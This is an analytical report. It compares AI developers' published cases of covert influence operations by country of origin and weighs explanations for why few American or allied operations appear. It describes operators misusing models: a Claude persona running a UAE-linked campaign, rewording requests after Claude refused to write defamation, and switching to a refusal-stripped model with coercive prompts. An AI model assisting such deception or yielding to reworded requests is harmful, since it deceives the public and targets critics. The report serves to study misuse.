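- A case counts if the company presents it as an influence operation. Scams, hacking, surveillance and attempts to recruit spies do not count. "VAGue Focus" does, because OpenAI described it as a mixture of social engineering and influence.
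- Each case counts once, whether it involved one person or hundreds.
- Origin means where the company places the operators, even if it says only "likely". An exile movement has its own entry. The client's country, if anyone knows it, does not affect the origin.

OpenAI's cases are as follows.

| Report | Operation | Stated origin | Principal, if stated | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Bad Grammar | Russia | None | Ukraine, Moldova, Baltic states, US |
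| May 2024 | Doppelganger | Russia | None | Europe and the US |
| May 2024 | Spamouflage | China | None | Chinese dissidents, foreign audiences |
| May 2024 | International Union of Virtual Media | Iran | None beyond the group itself | Readers of its website |
| May 2024 | Zero Zeno | Israel | The firm STOIC; no client named | US, Canada, Israel, India |
| June 2025 | Sneer Review | China | A user claimed to work for the Propaganda Department | Taiwan, Pakistan, US |
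| June 2025 | High Five | Philippines | A marketing firm; no client named | Philippines |
| June 2025 | VAGue Focus | China | None | US and European contacts |
| June 2025 | Helgoland Bite | Russia | None | Germany |
| June 2025 | Uncle Spam | China | None | US |
| June 2025 | STORM-2035 | Iran | None | US, UK, Ireland, Venezuela |
| October 2025 | Stop News | Russia | Apparently a marketing firm; no client named | Africa, UK |
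| October 2025 | Nine-emdash Line | China | None | Philippines and others |
| February 2026 | Trolling Stone | Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and others | A for-hire business took part; no client named | Argentina |
| February 2026 | No Bell | Russia | None | Sub-Saharan Africa |
| February 2026 | Fish Food | Russia | The Rybar network | Readers in several languages |
| February 2026 | Cyber Special Operations | China | Chinese law enforcement | Japan, dissidents worldwide |
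| June 2026 | Data Center Bandwagon | China | Probably a private firm with provincial clients | US, overseas Chinese |
| June 2026 | Tech and Tariffs | China | No institution identified | US, Italy, Japan, Taiwan |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute | Russia | None | US and Europe |
| October 2026 | Dark Clark | Russia | Possibly Politology, Wagner's influence branch | Latin America |
| October 2026 | Bogus Bylines | Iran | None | Readers of news on the US–Iran conflict |

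Anthropic's list is shorter but more varied.

| Report | Operation | Stated origin | Principal, if stated | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Influence-as-a-service network | Not stated | Unnamed clients | Several countries |
| September 2026 | Radio Lengo Songo | Russia | Politology | Central African Republic |
| September 2026 | Fake news sites | France | The agency LKM; no client named | US, Brazil, France, Democratic Republic of Congo |
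| September 2026 | Election platform | Turkey | The firm BBS; no client named | Malaysia |
| September 2026 | State-media staff | Russia | Russian state outlets | Moldova, Latin America, Africa, global viewers |
| September 2026 | "Soft war" campaigns | Iran | Three named state-aligned institutions | Iran and foreign audiences |
| September 2026 | Pro-Awami League news | Bangladesh | None found | Rural Bangladesh |
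| September 2026 | Cloned activist | Exile movement | MEK and NCRI | Iranians at home and abroad |
| September 2026 | Batches of 50 tweets | Kenya | Not identified | Kenya |
| September 2026 | Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | United Arab Emirates | UAE officials | European Parliament, UN bodies, Sudan debate |

In the totals, "US partners" means NATO members and countries that the United States has formally designated as major allies or defence partners.

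| Origin | OpenAI | Anthropic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| China | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Iran | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| North Korea | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All US adversaries** | **19 (86%)** | **3 (30%)** | **22 (69%)** |
| US partners: Israel, Philippines, France, Turkey, Kenya, UAE | 2 (9%) | 4 (40%) | 6 (19%) |
| Elsewhere, mixed or not stated | 1 (5%) | 3 (30%) | 4 (13%) |
| US government or American political actors | 0 | 0 | 0 |

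The missing OpenAI reports are unlikely to change the result. To bring the adversaries' share of the operations OpenAI reported below 60%, they would need to contain ten new operations from other countries and none from an adversary. They do include at least one domestic case, a covert campaign supporting the governing party's candidate in Ghana's presidential election, which OpenAI described in February 2025. This case and "High Five", in which a Philippine marketing firm produced comments praising President Ferdinand Marcos, show that OpenAI has sometimes exposed domestic campaigns in countries friendly to the United States.

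Most of the entries for China, Russia and Iran name no state institution. OpenAI often establishes only that the operators were probably in the country, or that they promoted its government's views. According to Antoniuk, OpenAI did not identify who was behind the Iranian operation it reported in October 2026. A finding that an operation came from an adversary country is therefore much weaker than a finding that the country's government ran it.

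### How real is the contrast between the companies?

The contrast is just as strong in 2026 alone, when each company described nine operations. Eight of OpenAI's came from adversaries, compared with three of Anthropic's. A random split of the 18 cases, nine to each company, would give OpenAI at least eight of the 11 adversary cases about one time in 40.

But the result depends partly on how Anthropic grouped its cases. Anthropic put four users who wrote for Russian state media under one heading, although they worked for different outlets and Anthropic referred to "all four operations". It also combined three Iranian institutions. If each of these counts separately, eight of Anthropic's 14 operations in 2026 (57%) came from Russia or Iran. Chance alone would then produce a gap like this about one time in eight, which is not very surprising.

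The absence of China from Anthropic's influence cases is also misleading, because Anthropic classified its Chinese cases as surveillance. One of these involved a user who tracked Uyghurs in Syria and planned to attack journalists from the Uyghur diaspora with mass complaints and networks of automated accounts. OpenAI called very similar tactics a covert influence operation when it wrote about "Cyber Special Operations".

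The surveillance section also includes a case apparently not run by a US adversary. Anthropic banned an account that it connected to S2T, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company. The user was building a system to sort people in Iran and the Gulf by location and politics, and had also created material for more than 255 invented social media accounts. Some posed as supporters of the Iranian government and others as its opponents. Anthropic thought the user was probably preparing the accounts for later use and found no evidence that anyone had deployed them.

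Adding both surveillance cases to the original count would raise Anthropic's adversary share from 30% to 33%. So OpenAI probably concentrates more on adversaries than Anthropic does, but the difference is smaller than the gap between 86% and 30%.

The two lists also overlap. Anthropic linked the Central African radio operation to Politology, the Wagner branch that OpenAI thought might be behind "Dark Clark" in Latin America. OpenAI connected the commercial network in Anthropic's first report to "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. The 32 cases therefore do not represent 32 independent organisations.

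### STOIC, the Israeli firm

OpenAI's first report on influence operations included one from Israel, a close US partner. People working for STOIC, a commercial company there, had used OpenAI's models to write articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook, X and several websites. OpenAI named the operation "Zero Zeno" and specified that it had disrupted the firm's activity, not the firm itself.

The operators also generated names and biographies for fake accounts, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in California. Much of their material was about the war in Gaza, and some was about India's elections. Meta banned STOIC from its platforms and sent it a letter demanding that it stop. OpenAI assessed that Zero Zeno, like the other four operations in the report, did not spread into authentic communities.

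OpenAI did not say who had hired STOIC. In June 2024 The New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had paid the firm to run a campaign aimed at American lawmakers. The ministry denied it. If the newspaper was right, the government of a US partner was covertly trying to influence Congress, but readers of OpenAI's report would have learned only that an Israeli company was involved.

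The case is good evidence that OpenAI does not automatically protect US partners. It is also the only operation in the OpenAI reports counted here that came from a US partner and targeted Americans. None of the nine operations OpenAI described in 2026 came solely from a US partner.

### The operation tied to UAE officials

Anthropic's most serious case involving a US partner was a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that the United Arab Emirates bans. One person ran it through an AI persona called "Deadshot", built on Claude and hosted on a private platform. A standing file used across hundreds of sessions described the model's mission as a coordinated operation "to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally".

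The operator managed five kinds of work at once:

- **Fake influencers.** About 300 inauthentic social media accounts spread the campaign's messages. On 4 June 2026, accounts on X posted nearly identical graphics connecting the Sudanese Muslim Brotherhood to instability in the region.
- **A cloned organisation.** The operator set up a front group that copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation and published human rights reports that the state had written.
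- **Testimony.** Claude wrote speeches for two named people to deliver at the 62nd session of the UN Human Rights Council. The operator also borrowed the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation, so that the material would seem to come from independent local witnesses.
- **Files on politicians and reporters.** The operator profiled 18 members of the European Parliament, as well as prominent journalists.
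- **Files on UN investigators.** Further dossiers targeted Special Rapporteurs, the UN's independent experts, who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

The Emirati campaign against the Brotherhood depended on hiding the government's role. An internal report called the accounts' apparent "independence" the network's "greatest strategic asset". An open campaign would have been ordinary politics, since governments routinely brief legislators and dispute critical reports. The borrowed identities could also have damaged the two real organisations, because people who discovered the deception might have distrusted their genuine work.

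Anthropic links the operation to UAE officials based on the recipients named in the instructions and the operator's funding of the accounts. This evidence could also fit a contractor hoping to sell a finished campaign to the government. Anthropic's heading calls the operation "UAE-directed", but its account does not describe an order from an official.

The report is also inconsistent about whether the testimony was delivered. In its summary of trends, Anthropic lists ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session". In its description of the case, it says only that the operator wanted two people to deliver the speeches, and that it could not confirm whether any testimony reached its intended audience. Council sessions are public, so Anthropic could have settled this by comparing the speeches with the recordings. This matters because testimony that a state wrote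 for supposedly independent witnesses could affect an inquiry into its conduct, even if the 300 accounts had persuaded nobody.

Anthropic placed the operation in Category Three of the Breakout Scale because it ran on several platforms. The company named a government that has a formal defence partnership with the United States, and described conduct at least as deceptive as much of what OpenAI reports from Russia. No other case in the count implicates a US partner's government this directly.

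### Firms in France and Turkey

Two more of Anthropic's cases came from companies in NATO countries, but the companies' locations reveal little about who wanted the campaigns.

LKM Company, the French advertising agency behind about 70 fake news sites, published at least 8,913 articles in roughly 20 languages. It paired each site with an account on X and used more than 250 other accounts to comment on the stories. The sites' supposed reporters did not exist, and some articles came from real journalists' work. The company used Claude to rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, add politics to stories that had none, and move stories to unrelated countries without their original context.

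The agency registered the sites' domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025 and hosted the sites together, which allowed Anthropic to trace them to one Claude account. On 11 September 2025, several sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic counted 318 articles on Congo, which typically supported the Congolese government. An X account that called itself a Congolese civilian "digital army" followed several of the network's accounts.

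That pattern might point to a Congolese customer, but Anthropic found no evidence that any government had directed the work. The network also targeted the United States, Brazil and France, and changed its politics depending on who was paying. The report does not rule out an American political group as one of the customers. Anthropic found little engagement with the articles from real readers.

The Turkish company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, sold its Malaysian election platform as a "military-grade" system for political operations, but publicly presented it as a defence against disinformation. The platform combined census and voter data to exploit divisions over race, religion and royalty. Its fake accounts went through a warm-up period to look real before they joined a campaign, and customers could set how many artificial views each target would receive. Anthropic saw a request for one million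 views on the account of Malaysia's sitting prime minister.

The operators also invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups. When Claude identified one document as material for political defamation and refused to help, the operators tried milder wording. They also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that they got it. The request for views supported the prime minister, but that does not show that he or his government ordered it.

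BBS, a company in Istanbul, ran a fake news site called "Malaysia Pulse". The site republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets, including Sputnik and Xinhua, and removed the outlets' names so that the stories looked like independent Malaysian reporting. An investigator who relied only on the site's content might easily have blamed Russia or China.

The table lists countries by where the operators worked. If it listed them by who benefited, Congo and Malaysia might replace France and Turkey. Neither version would show that the French or Turkish government ran these campaigns. Of the six operations from US partners, only the UAE case has a stated link to a government.

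### Google and Microsoft

Google's January 2025 report on Gemini misuse resembled OpenAI's pattern more than Anthropic's. Its influence cases concerned Iran, China and Russia, and Iranian operators accounted for about three quarters of the use it attributed to influence operations. That figure measures how much they used Gemini, so it isn't comparable with a count of cases. One busy Iranian group could generate more use than several smaller groups in other countries.

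Microsoft is harder to compare because its best-known report on AI misuse concerned hacking. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI described five state-linked groups that had used OpenAI's models, two from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea. Their hacking does not count as an influence operation, but the countries are the same.

Both companies organised this work largely around state-linked groups that their security teams were already tracking. A marketing firm in Nairobi or a lone party supporter in Bangladesh would be unlikely to be among them. Anthropic's wider range may therefore partly reflect its choice to write about commercial and domestic operators as well as states, and not only who was misusing its model.

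### Does OpenAI's framing affect what it reports?

OpenAI has sometimes described its work against misuse in openly political terms. In October 2025, it spoke of building AI shaped by "the democratic principles America has always stood for" and of preventing authoritarian regimes from using its tools to control citizens or coerce other states. In June 2026, it presented interference by "authoritarian regimes and their proxies" as the threat and also warned of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics".

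A covert campaign by a democracy doesn't fit that description well, no matter how deceptive it is. Investigators who use the description to set priorities might look harder at Chinese users than at a political consultancy in Virginia, and managers might consider a Chinese case more suitable to publish.

However, OpenAI's choice of cases looks similar in reports without the political language. OpenAI introduced the task in neutral terms in its reports of May 2024, February 2026 and August 2026, and eight of the ten operations in them came from China, Russia or Iran. All four operations in the October 2025 and June 2026 reports, which used the political language, came from those countries. But four cases are too few to show that the framing made a difference, and the June report was specifically about China. If OpenAI does favour adversary cases, the preference probably does not depend on how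 it introduces a particular report.

The framing may have more influence on how OpenAI describes a case. It called the data centre campaign "PRC-linked" (PRC is the People's Republic of China), although the operators probably worked for a private technology company. It described Zero Zeno as the work of STOIC, a commercial company in Israel. The difference is defensible, because OpenAI had some evidence that the Chinese company served provincial governments and named no client for STOIC. But the same standard should apply to both companies, and a private firm's nationality is not evidence that its government is involved.

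The press did not always preserve the distinction. KQED's headline, for example, listed Israel beside Russia and China as the sources of the operations.

### What the published cases cannot show

A case reaches a table like this only if an operation exists, uses the developer's model, gets caught and appears in a report. The number of published cases from a country is therefore:

published cases = operations × share using the model × share the company finds × share it publishes

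Suppose two countries each run 100 operations, and 50 of each country's operations use the same chatbot. The developer finds 20 of the first country's 50 and publishes 10 of those cases. It finds 5 of the second country's 50 and publishes 1. Readers would see ten times as many cases from the first country, even though both ran the same number of operations. Nobody outside the company could discover this from its reports, and the company itself would not know how many operations it had missed.

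OpenAI had already acted against the Kenyan user before it tipped off Anthropic, but none of the seven OpenAI reports in the count describes a domestic Kenyan operation. So OpenAI had evidently found at least one case outside the adversary states that it left out of those reports. One example is not enough to tell how many others there are, or whether OpenAI also left out a similar proportion of its Russian and Chinese cases.

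Anthropic's list could understate the adversaries' share as easily as OpenAI's could overstate it. Anthropic published the cases it considered most notable and novel. By 2026 another set of Russian fake accounts offered little that was new, so this standard favored cases like the exile movement that cloned an activist. Anthropic might therefore have banned many more Russian and Chinese operators than its report suggests.

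Counting cases equally also hides their size. The Chinese programme with hundreds of staff and the lone operator in Bangladesh each count as one case. A table weighted by staff, accounts or harm might put China far ahead, but the companies do not publish those figures consistently enough to make one.

The absence of American operations is also weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the 32 cases were a random sample of all the operations that use these models, the true American share could plausibly be as high as about 9%, since a sample of 32 would then contain no American operations about one time in 20. The published cases are not a random sample, so the real share could be higher still. Commercial firms add to the doubt because nobody has publicly identified the customers behind the French network, which wrote for American readers among others.

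## Why might American and allied operations go unreported?

The US military has used fake accounts for years, and researchers have found AI-written accounts that may well have belonged to a domestic American campaign. AI developers may have reported no such cases because adversaries run more operations, because investigators receive more leads about adversaries, or because American operators use tools that no developer monitors. Companies may also be reluctant to embarrass a friendly government, as social media platforms sometimes have been. But nobody appears to have shown that an AI developer found an American operation and chose not to disclose it.

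### Fake accounts run by the US military

In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta removed two overlapping sets of accounts that had promoted American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* (2022) called this the most extensive covert pro-Western activity that open-source researchers had examined. The operators ran sham news outlets, launched petitions and invented people whose faces were made by a generative adversarial network, a type of AI image generator in use well before ChatGPT. Few real people responded, and the average tweet received 0.49 likes. The two accounts with the most followers in Twitter's data declared a connection to the US military.

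Twitter listed the United States and Britain as the presumptive countries of origin, while Meta named only the United States. Neither company said at first which organisation was responsible. That November, Meta's *Third Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) linked the network to "individuals associated with the US military" and described it alongside networks from China and Russia, in the same format. So an American company can expose an operation connected to its own government.

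But Facebook had known for about two years that the US military was running fake accounts. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) described a campaign, begun in spring 2020, to discredit Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines in the Philippines. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X that matched former officials' descriptions of the operation, many of them posing as Filipinos. In Central Asia and the Middle East, military accounts spread the claim that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin and were therefore forbidden under Islamic law. A senior defence official acknowledged that the military had secretly disparaged China's vaccine. Reuters could not establish how many people saw the posts or whether anyone died because of them.

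According to people familiar with the exchange, Facebook executives warned the Pentagon in the summer of 2020 that their staff had easily identified the accounts. The military asked Facebook to leave the accounts up because it was using many of them for counterterrorism, and promised to stop posting about Covid-19. Some stayed active. When the vaccine posts continued, Facebook complained to the new Biden administration, again in private. The White House ordered the military to stop in spring 2021. Three years later, X removed the Philippine accounts, but only after Reuters asked about them.

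Facebook's private warnings may have ended the campaign sooner than a public report would have. Still, it is hard to imagine Facebook warning a Chinese propaganda office and leaving its accounts in place. Gleicher had promised in 2019 that Facebook would immediately announce the removal of any government's network, but that promise did not cover networks it found and left alone.

The vaccine campaign ended more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so no chatbot developer could have reported it. It is still evidence of what the US government has been willing to do and how an American company responded. In February 2024 General Dynamics IT, the military's main contractor for the campaign, won a $493 million contract to keep providing the military with clandestine influence services, although a Pentagon audit had criticised it for doing too little to hide where the accounts came from.

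### Operations that used AI

*Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024), a study from Clemson University, describes the clearest case of AI-written accounts in American politics. At least 686 accounts on X posed as conservative Americans and used language models to reply to real users' posts. They supported Donald Trump, attacked four Democratic candidates for the Senate and took sides in two Republican primaries. They also posted about sport, probably as camouflage. By mid-September 2024 they had written more than 130,000 posts and received only 3,131 likes, though a typical reply got several dozen views because it appeared under someone else's post.

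The operators first used an OpenAI model. The researchers know this because one account, replying to Senator Sherrod Brown, introduced itself as a language model trained by OpenAI. In June 2024 the operators switched to Dolphin, a model that its creator had modified to refuse fewer requests. They apparently also used the creator's standard instructions, which include a threat that a kitten will die each time the model refuses. It isn't clear why they switched, but OpenAI may have banned them, or its model may have refused too often.

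Linvill and Warren thought the network was too large and technically skilled for a lone enthusiast, and that a foreign state would be unlikely to care about those primaries. They called a domestic campaign "possible, if not likely", but did not identify a sponsor. None of the seven OpenAI reports in the tally describes the network, but the tally omits what OpenAI published between August 2024 and February 2025, when a report on it would most likely have appeared.

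In 2025 Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies digital threats to civil society, exposed a more dangerous operation. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 50 fake X accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. The researchers named the network "PRISONBREAK" after its conduct on 23 June 2025, when Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran between 11:17 and 12:18. At 12:05 one account posted an AI-generated video of the strike, which several international news outlets mistook for real footage. From 12:36 the accounts told people the area was safe and urged them to go to the prison and free the inmates. Most of these posts reached almost nobody, but one had 46,000 views.

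The operators also made a fake music video in which three well-known Iranian singers, all of whom had spent time in prison for supporting protests, appeared to call for revolution. Other posts imitated BBC Persian, which confirmed that it had not produced them.

Fittarelli and colleagues judged that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, was most likely responsible. The timing of the prison video suggested that its makers knew about the strike in advance. The researchers gave American involvement a "medium-high" likelihood, but several details fitted it less well, including the accounts' Middle Eastern working hours and the Israeli foreign minister's repost of the video. A firm conclusion would require login data that only X has. The researchers sent X a list of the accounts but had received no reply when they published.

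Mistakes such as blurred bodies and a duplicated neck tattoo revealed the use of AI, but not whose model made a video. None of the OpenAI or Anthropic cases in the tally matches the network. This is weak evidence of neglect by either company, because the operators may have used a video generator from a company that publishes no threat reports.

Other AI-assisted networks in American politics are smaller or harder to interpret. *Only Skin Deep AI Lifestyle Accounts Influencing Political Discourse* (Fecher, Warren and colleagues, 2025) describes accounts that posed as models, jewellery sellers and artists while promoting a partisan view before the 2024 election. The German broadcaster DW quoted a researcher's post on X saying that another network aimed at that election could easily have been the work of one person. The investigative outlet The Insider reported on a domestic network in which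 a quarter of the posts appeared at more than 200 words a minute, too fast for a human typist. That speed is good evidence of automation, but it doesn't show who was paying.

Finding the sponsor is the hardest part of such cases. Facebook could name Turning Point Action as the client of Rally Forge, the marketing firm it banned in 2020, but that campaign relied on teenagers rather than a language model. If a company or party secretly paid for AI-written accounts today, fewer employees would be involved who could talk to a reporter.

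### Do adversaries simply run more operations?

American and allied operations may be less common. The Chinese programme that OpenAI described in February 2026 had hundreds of staff, and nothing on that scale has come to light in the United States. A large enough difference in volume could explain the gap in reporting without any bias by developers.

Suppose that China, Russia and Iran together ran ten operations for every American one, and that a developer was equally likely to catch and publish any of them. The chance that none of the 22 published cases from these four countries would be American is then about one in eight. At a ratio of five to one, the chance is about one in 55. So a tenfold difference could plausibly explain the absence of American cases, but a fivefold difference probably could not.

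Nobody knows what share of covert influence operations are American or allied. Most known operations come from adversaries, but Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory pointed out that researchers had overwhelmingly studied authoritarian states such as Russia, China and Iran. The count of known operations therefore partly reflects where researchers looked.

Volume also does little to explain why US partners account for 40% of Anthropic's cases but only 9% of OpenAI's, since both companies draw from the same pool of operators. Their users may differ, but their choices about what to investigate and publish probably differ too. Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial threat report* went beyond the usual countries, covering three newly disrupted operations, one each from Benin, Ghana and China. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a company can find operations in smaller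 countries if it looks there.

### Where investigators get their leads

The best quantitative evidence of selective reporting comes from research on hacking, where private companies have published threat reports for much longer than AI developers have. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) examines whether commercial security firms neglected attacks on civil society, such as those on activists, charities and journalists. It uses 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 from commercial firms and 71 from independent research centres such as Citizen Lab.

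Only 82 of the 629 commercial reports (13%) discussed an attack on civil society, and only 22 made it their main subject. Of the firms' 40 attributions of these attacks to a state, 35 (88%) were to China, Russia or Iran. The independent centres reported six campaigns by those three states and 11 by governments that did not appear in the commercial reports: three each by Ethiopia and Mexico, and one each by Kazakhstan, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

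The firms were selective even about a single attacker. They published 57 reports on APT28, a Russian military intelligence hacking group. Only 15 mentioned civil society, although one firm had found that activists, journalists and non-governmental organisations made up 36% of the group's targets in one campaign.

Maschmeyer and colleagues blame cybersecurity firms' business model for gaps in public reporting. A public report advertises a firm's skill to customers who can afford its services, so the firm prefers to report on famous attackers and rich victims. Charities get less attention because they can't pay. Most of these firms are in North America, where customers worry mostly about the main rivals of the United States.

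The finding may not apply directly to AI developers, even though OpenAI's share of adversary cases, 86%, is almost the same. The study concerns hacking. Independent centres also select their cases, as noted in the study. Citizen Lab looks for threats to civil society, so its cases are no more a random sample than the firms' are. AI developers also differ from those firms because they investigate their own users and do not sell protection to the targets of influence operations.

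AI developers may, however, have a commercial reason to publicise adversary cases. The consultancy Forrester, in *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, defends developers' threat reports as useful but also calls them marketing, because they reassure customers that the developer can detect and stop abuse. Exposing a Russian intelligence service probably reassures customers more than exposing an American firm. But the same motive would lead developers to publish the most impressive adversary cases, and OpenAI has published several operations that reached hardly any audience.

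The independent centres added several US partners to the list of attackers, but neither they nor the firms attributed an attack on civil society to the United States. Independence from commercial pressure may therefore help to reveal allied operations but do little to reveal American ones. The military networks of 2022 became public because Twitter and Meta, which held the data, shared it with outsiders.

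Tips may do more than marketing to determine which operations get reported. All Eyes on Wagner, which prompted Anthropic's investigation in the Central African Republic, exists to track a Russian organisation, so its leads will be about Russians however fairly Anthropic treats them. Government tips are likely to be even more selective. DiResta, who helped run a research partnership that monitored the 2020 US election, recalls that the State Department's Global Engagement Center sent it 15 relevant tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. That office's job was to counter foreign propaganda, and no US government office is responsible for telling technology companies about the Pentagon's fake accounts.

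Access restrictions could also make adversaries easier to spot. OpenAI's block on China and Russia probably deters casual users more than determined operators. If the block kept away nine out of ten ordinary users but only half the operators, the odds that a remaining user was an operator would be five times higher. An American operator works among millions of ordinary customers and breaks no location rule.

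The block also hides some operations from OpenAI, because some operators will give up on ChatGPT and use a Chinese model that OpenAI cannot monitor. Developers have also caught operations in Israel, France, Turkey, Kenya and the Philippines without the help of a block. Access blocks may somewhat increase the adversaries' share of reported operations, but they cannot be the main reason that no American operation appears.

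### When the operator is a friendly government

Sophie Zhang worked on fake engagement at Facebook from January 2018 until the company fired her in September 2020. In The Ballot's *Where Facebook lets fake accounts fly* (2021), she described an internal list that ranked countries by priority, with the United States and India at or near the top. Azerbaijan was on the second level, but Facebook was slow to act against a huge operation there, even though the ruling party's official accounts controlled part of it. The operation's staff, who worked regular hours and took lunch breaks, flooded opposition politicians' posts with abuse.

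Global Voices' *How Azerbaijan's government abused Facebook's loopholes* (2021) summarised a Guardian investigation based partly on Zhang's evidence. According to that investigation, Facebook prioritised problems that attracted international media attention or affected the United States and its adversaries. In a statement to The Guardian, quoted by the left-wing British news site The Canary, Facebook said it "fundamentally" disagreed with Zhang's description of its priorities.

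If Zhang is right, her account explains missing cases from Azerbaijan or Honduras better than missing cases from the United States. A company that gives American elections the highest priority should be more likely to find an American operation aimed at them, as Facebook did with Rally Forge. That priority would help it less in finding an American operation aimed at Kyrgyzstan.

Zhang's experience in India is more relevant to how companies treat governments. She found networks of fake accounts supporting politicians from several Indian parties, and Facebook acted on them within weeks. But when she discovered that one network was connected to a sitting member of parliament, the colleagues who had already approved its removal stopped answering her questions about it.

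In 2023 The Washington Post reported a similar delay over the Chinar Corps, the Indian army's main force in Kashmir. Meta's investigators had raised concerns about fake accounts connected to the corps. According to Outlook India's summary of the findings, *Meta's Indian Team Delays Action On Indian Army's Alleged Misinformation Campaign*, former employees said the company's Indian team had held up action for a year because it feared antagonising the government and exposing local staff to legal consequences. Army officials defended the operation to Facebook and Twitter as a response to Pakistani misinformation. The Pakistan Observer added that Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, eventually decided that the accounts had to be removed. Meta took the pages down without announcing it.

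Twitter removed accounts from a similar network and shared the data, but it did not say who ran them. Stanford Internet Observatory's *My Heart Belongs to Kashmir* described accounts that posed as proud Kashmiris and soldiers' relatives, including two that existed to target individual critics. The researchers said they could not independently attribute the network from open sources, but they pointed to press articles about the Indian army's Chinar Corps. The Wire, an Indian news site, described the Stanford report as linking the accounts to the army.

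India is a major defence partner of the United States, and Meta's public reports left out an Indian operation that the company had found, debated and removed. This is direct evidence that fear of a government can affect how quickly a company acts and whether it publishes. An American AI developer would have even more reason to fear the US government, because its executives and most of its staff live under US jurisdiction.

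Some evidence also weighs against this explanation. Meta eventually disclosed the military network, and Anthropic named officials of the United Arab Emirates, another US defence partner. OpenAI included an Israeli firm in its first report. But the UAE and Israel have less power over an American company than the US government does, so these cases only partly test the explanation.

AI developers also want governments as customers. Their public terms do not appear to permit influence operations. When Anthropic opened its models to selected US agencies in 2024, it said it would allow some foreign intelligence analysis but keep its ban on disinformation campaigns. OpenAI's general usage policy prohibits foreign and domestic election interference. But a government contract can modify a company's general policy, and few of these contracts are public. If an agency runs a model on its own closed network,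 the developer may also be unable to see the requests. The agency would then have to police itself, which the Pentagon did badly in 2020.

### Domestic politics and lawful secrecy

A developer that exposed a network supporting one American party could expect that party to accuse it of election interference. The risk has grown since Facebook banned Rally Forge. DiResta describes how, from 2023, congressional investigators and others portrayed contact between platforms, researchers and government agencies as a censorship conspiracy. By early 2024 X had reportedly withdrawn from most of the industry's information sharing on influence networks. The Global Engagement Center lost its funding, and the Stanford Internet Observatory closed. The observatory had published more than 70 analyses since 2019 and helped expose the US military's accounts.

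DiResta worked at the observatory and blames political pressure for its closure, so she is not a neutral source. Whatever the reason for the closure, there are now fewer outsiders a company could give a sensitive American case to, and fewer who could find one without the company's help.

It is hard to test how much this has affected AI developers. OpenAI published its first report on influence operations in May 2024, after the political climate had changed, so there is no earlier period for comparison. If fear explains the absence of American cases, companies are probably avoiding all domestic controversy, because a company that feared only the party in power might still publish cases against the opposition. But the absence may have another cause.

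American sponsors also have less need to invent people. An American energy company that wants to influence opinion about a tariff can secretly fund a residents' group or pay influencers, often without breaking the law. A Chinese provincial government can't easily recruit sincere residents in Ohio, so it is more likely to fake them. An AI developer might see the energy company's agency drafting posts for real people and have no way to know that the company is funding them.

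Some American campaigners may also lose access without appearing in a threat report. OpenAI could close a deceptive campaign's account under its rule against mass campaign messages and never investigate who was behind it.

These points don't cover the military, which created fake Filipino personas because real Filipinos would have been harder to recruit in secret. According to Reuters, the US military also uses front groups, social media influencers and covertly placed advertisements, and in 2019 Trump authorised the CIA to run false identities on Chinese social media. OpenAI would learn of such work only if someone used its models for it. Operators can easily avoid using them, as those behind the Clemson network did when they moved from an OpenAI model to Dolphin and carried on.

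Adversaries can also use Dolphin. The availability of other models would explain the missing American cases only if Americans were more likely than adversaries to switch to them, and one network is not enough to establish that.

### Which explanations fit best?

Adversaries probably account for such a large share of reported cases mostly because they run more operations and developers get better leads on them. This explanation fits what researchers know about Chinese and Russian operations, and it doesn't require anyone at a developer to act in bad faith. It is less convincing as a full explanation for the absence of American cases. The platforms' history gives reason to suspect that companies handle some of those cases quietly, and the lawful alternatives open to American sponsors probably matter too. The evidence for quiet handling comes from Facebook, though, and OpenAI or Anthropic may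 behave better or worse.

Developers already hold much of the data that would settle the question.

| Explanation | Data needed | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Adversaries run more operations | A random audit of accounts that produce political content, by country | The audit finds the same imbalance as the published reports |
| Leads favour adversary cases | The origin of each investigation: a tip, a classifier or a random check | Random checks find American operations but tips rarely do |
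| Access blocks expose adversaries | Detection rates for similar operations inside and outside blocked countries | Investigators catch far more of those in blocked countries |
| Companies avoid offending governments or parties | All bans for influence operations by country, including unpublished ones | The company has banned American operators but not reported them |
| American operators use other tools | The models behind operations that outsiders discover | American operators use unmonitored models more often than others do |

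The audit would be expensive because it would need to cover enough accounts to find rare operations. Zhang suggested a cheaper test to The Ballot. Governments would have experts set up fake operations on a platform and count how many the company caught. The company would know about the test in general but not its details.

The same test could work for AI developers. Suppose the testers ran 40 operations with identical methods, 20 that appeared to come from Russia and 20 from Virginia. If the developer caught 15 of the Russian ones and five of the American ones, the difference in detection alone would make Russian operations look three times as common as American ones. If it caught 15 of each, investigators would have to look beyond detection to explain why American operations go unreported. The testers should probably not work for the US government, because it would then be measuring how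 well a company could detect operations like its own.

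## What protects people who are wrongly identified, and what would work better?

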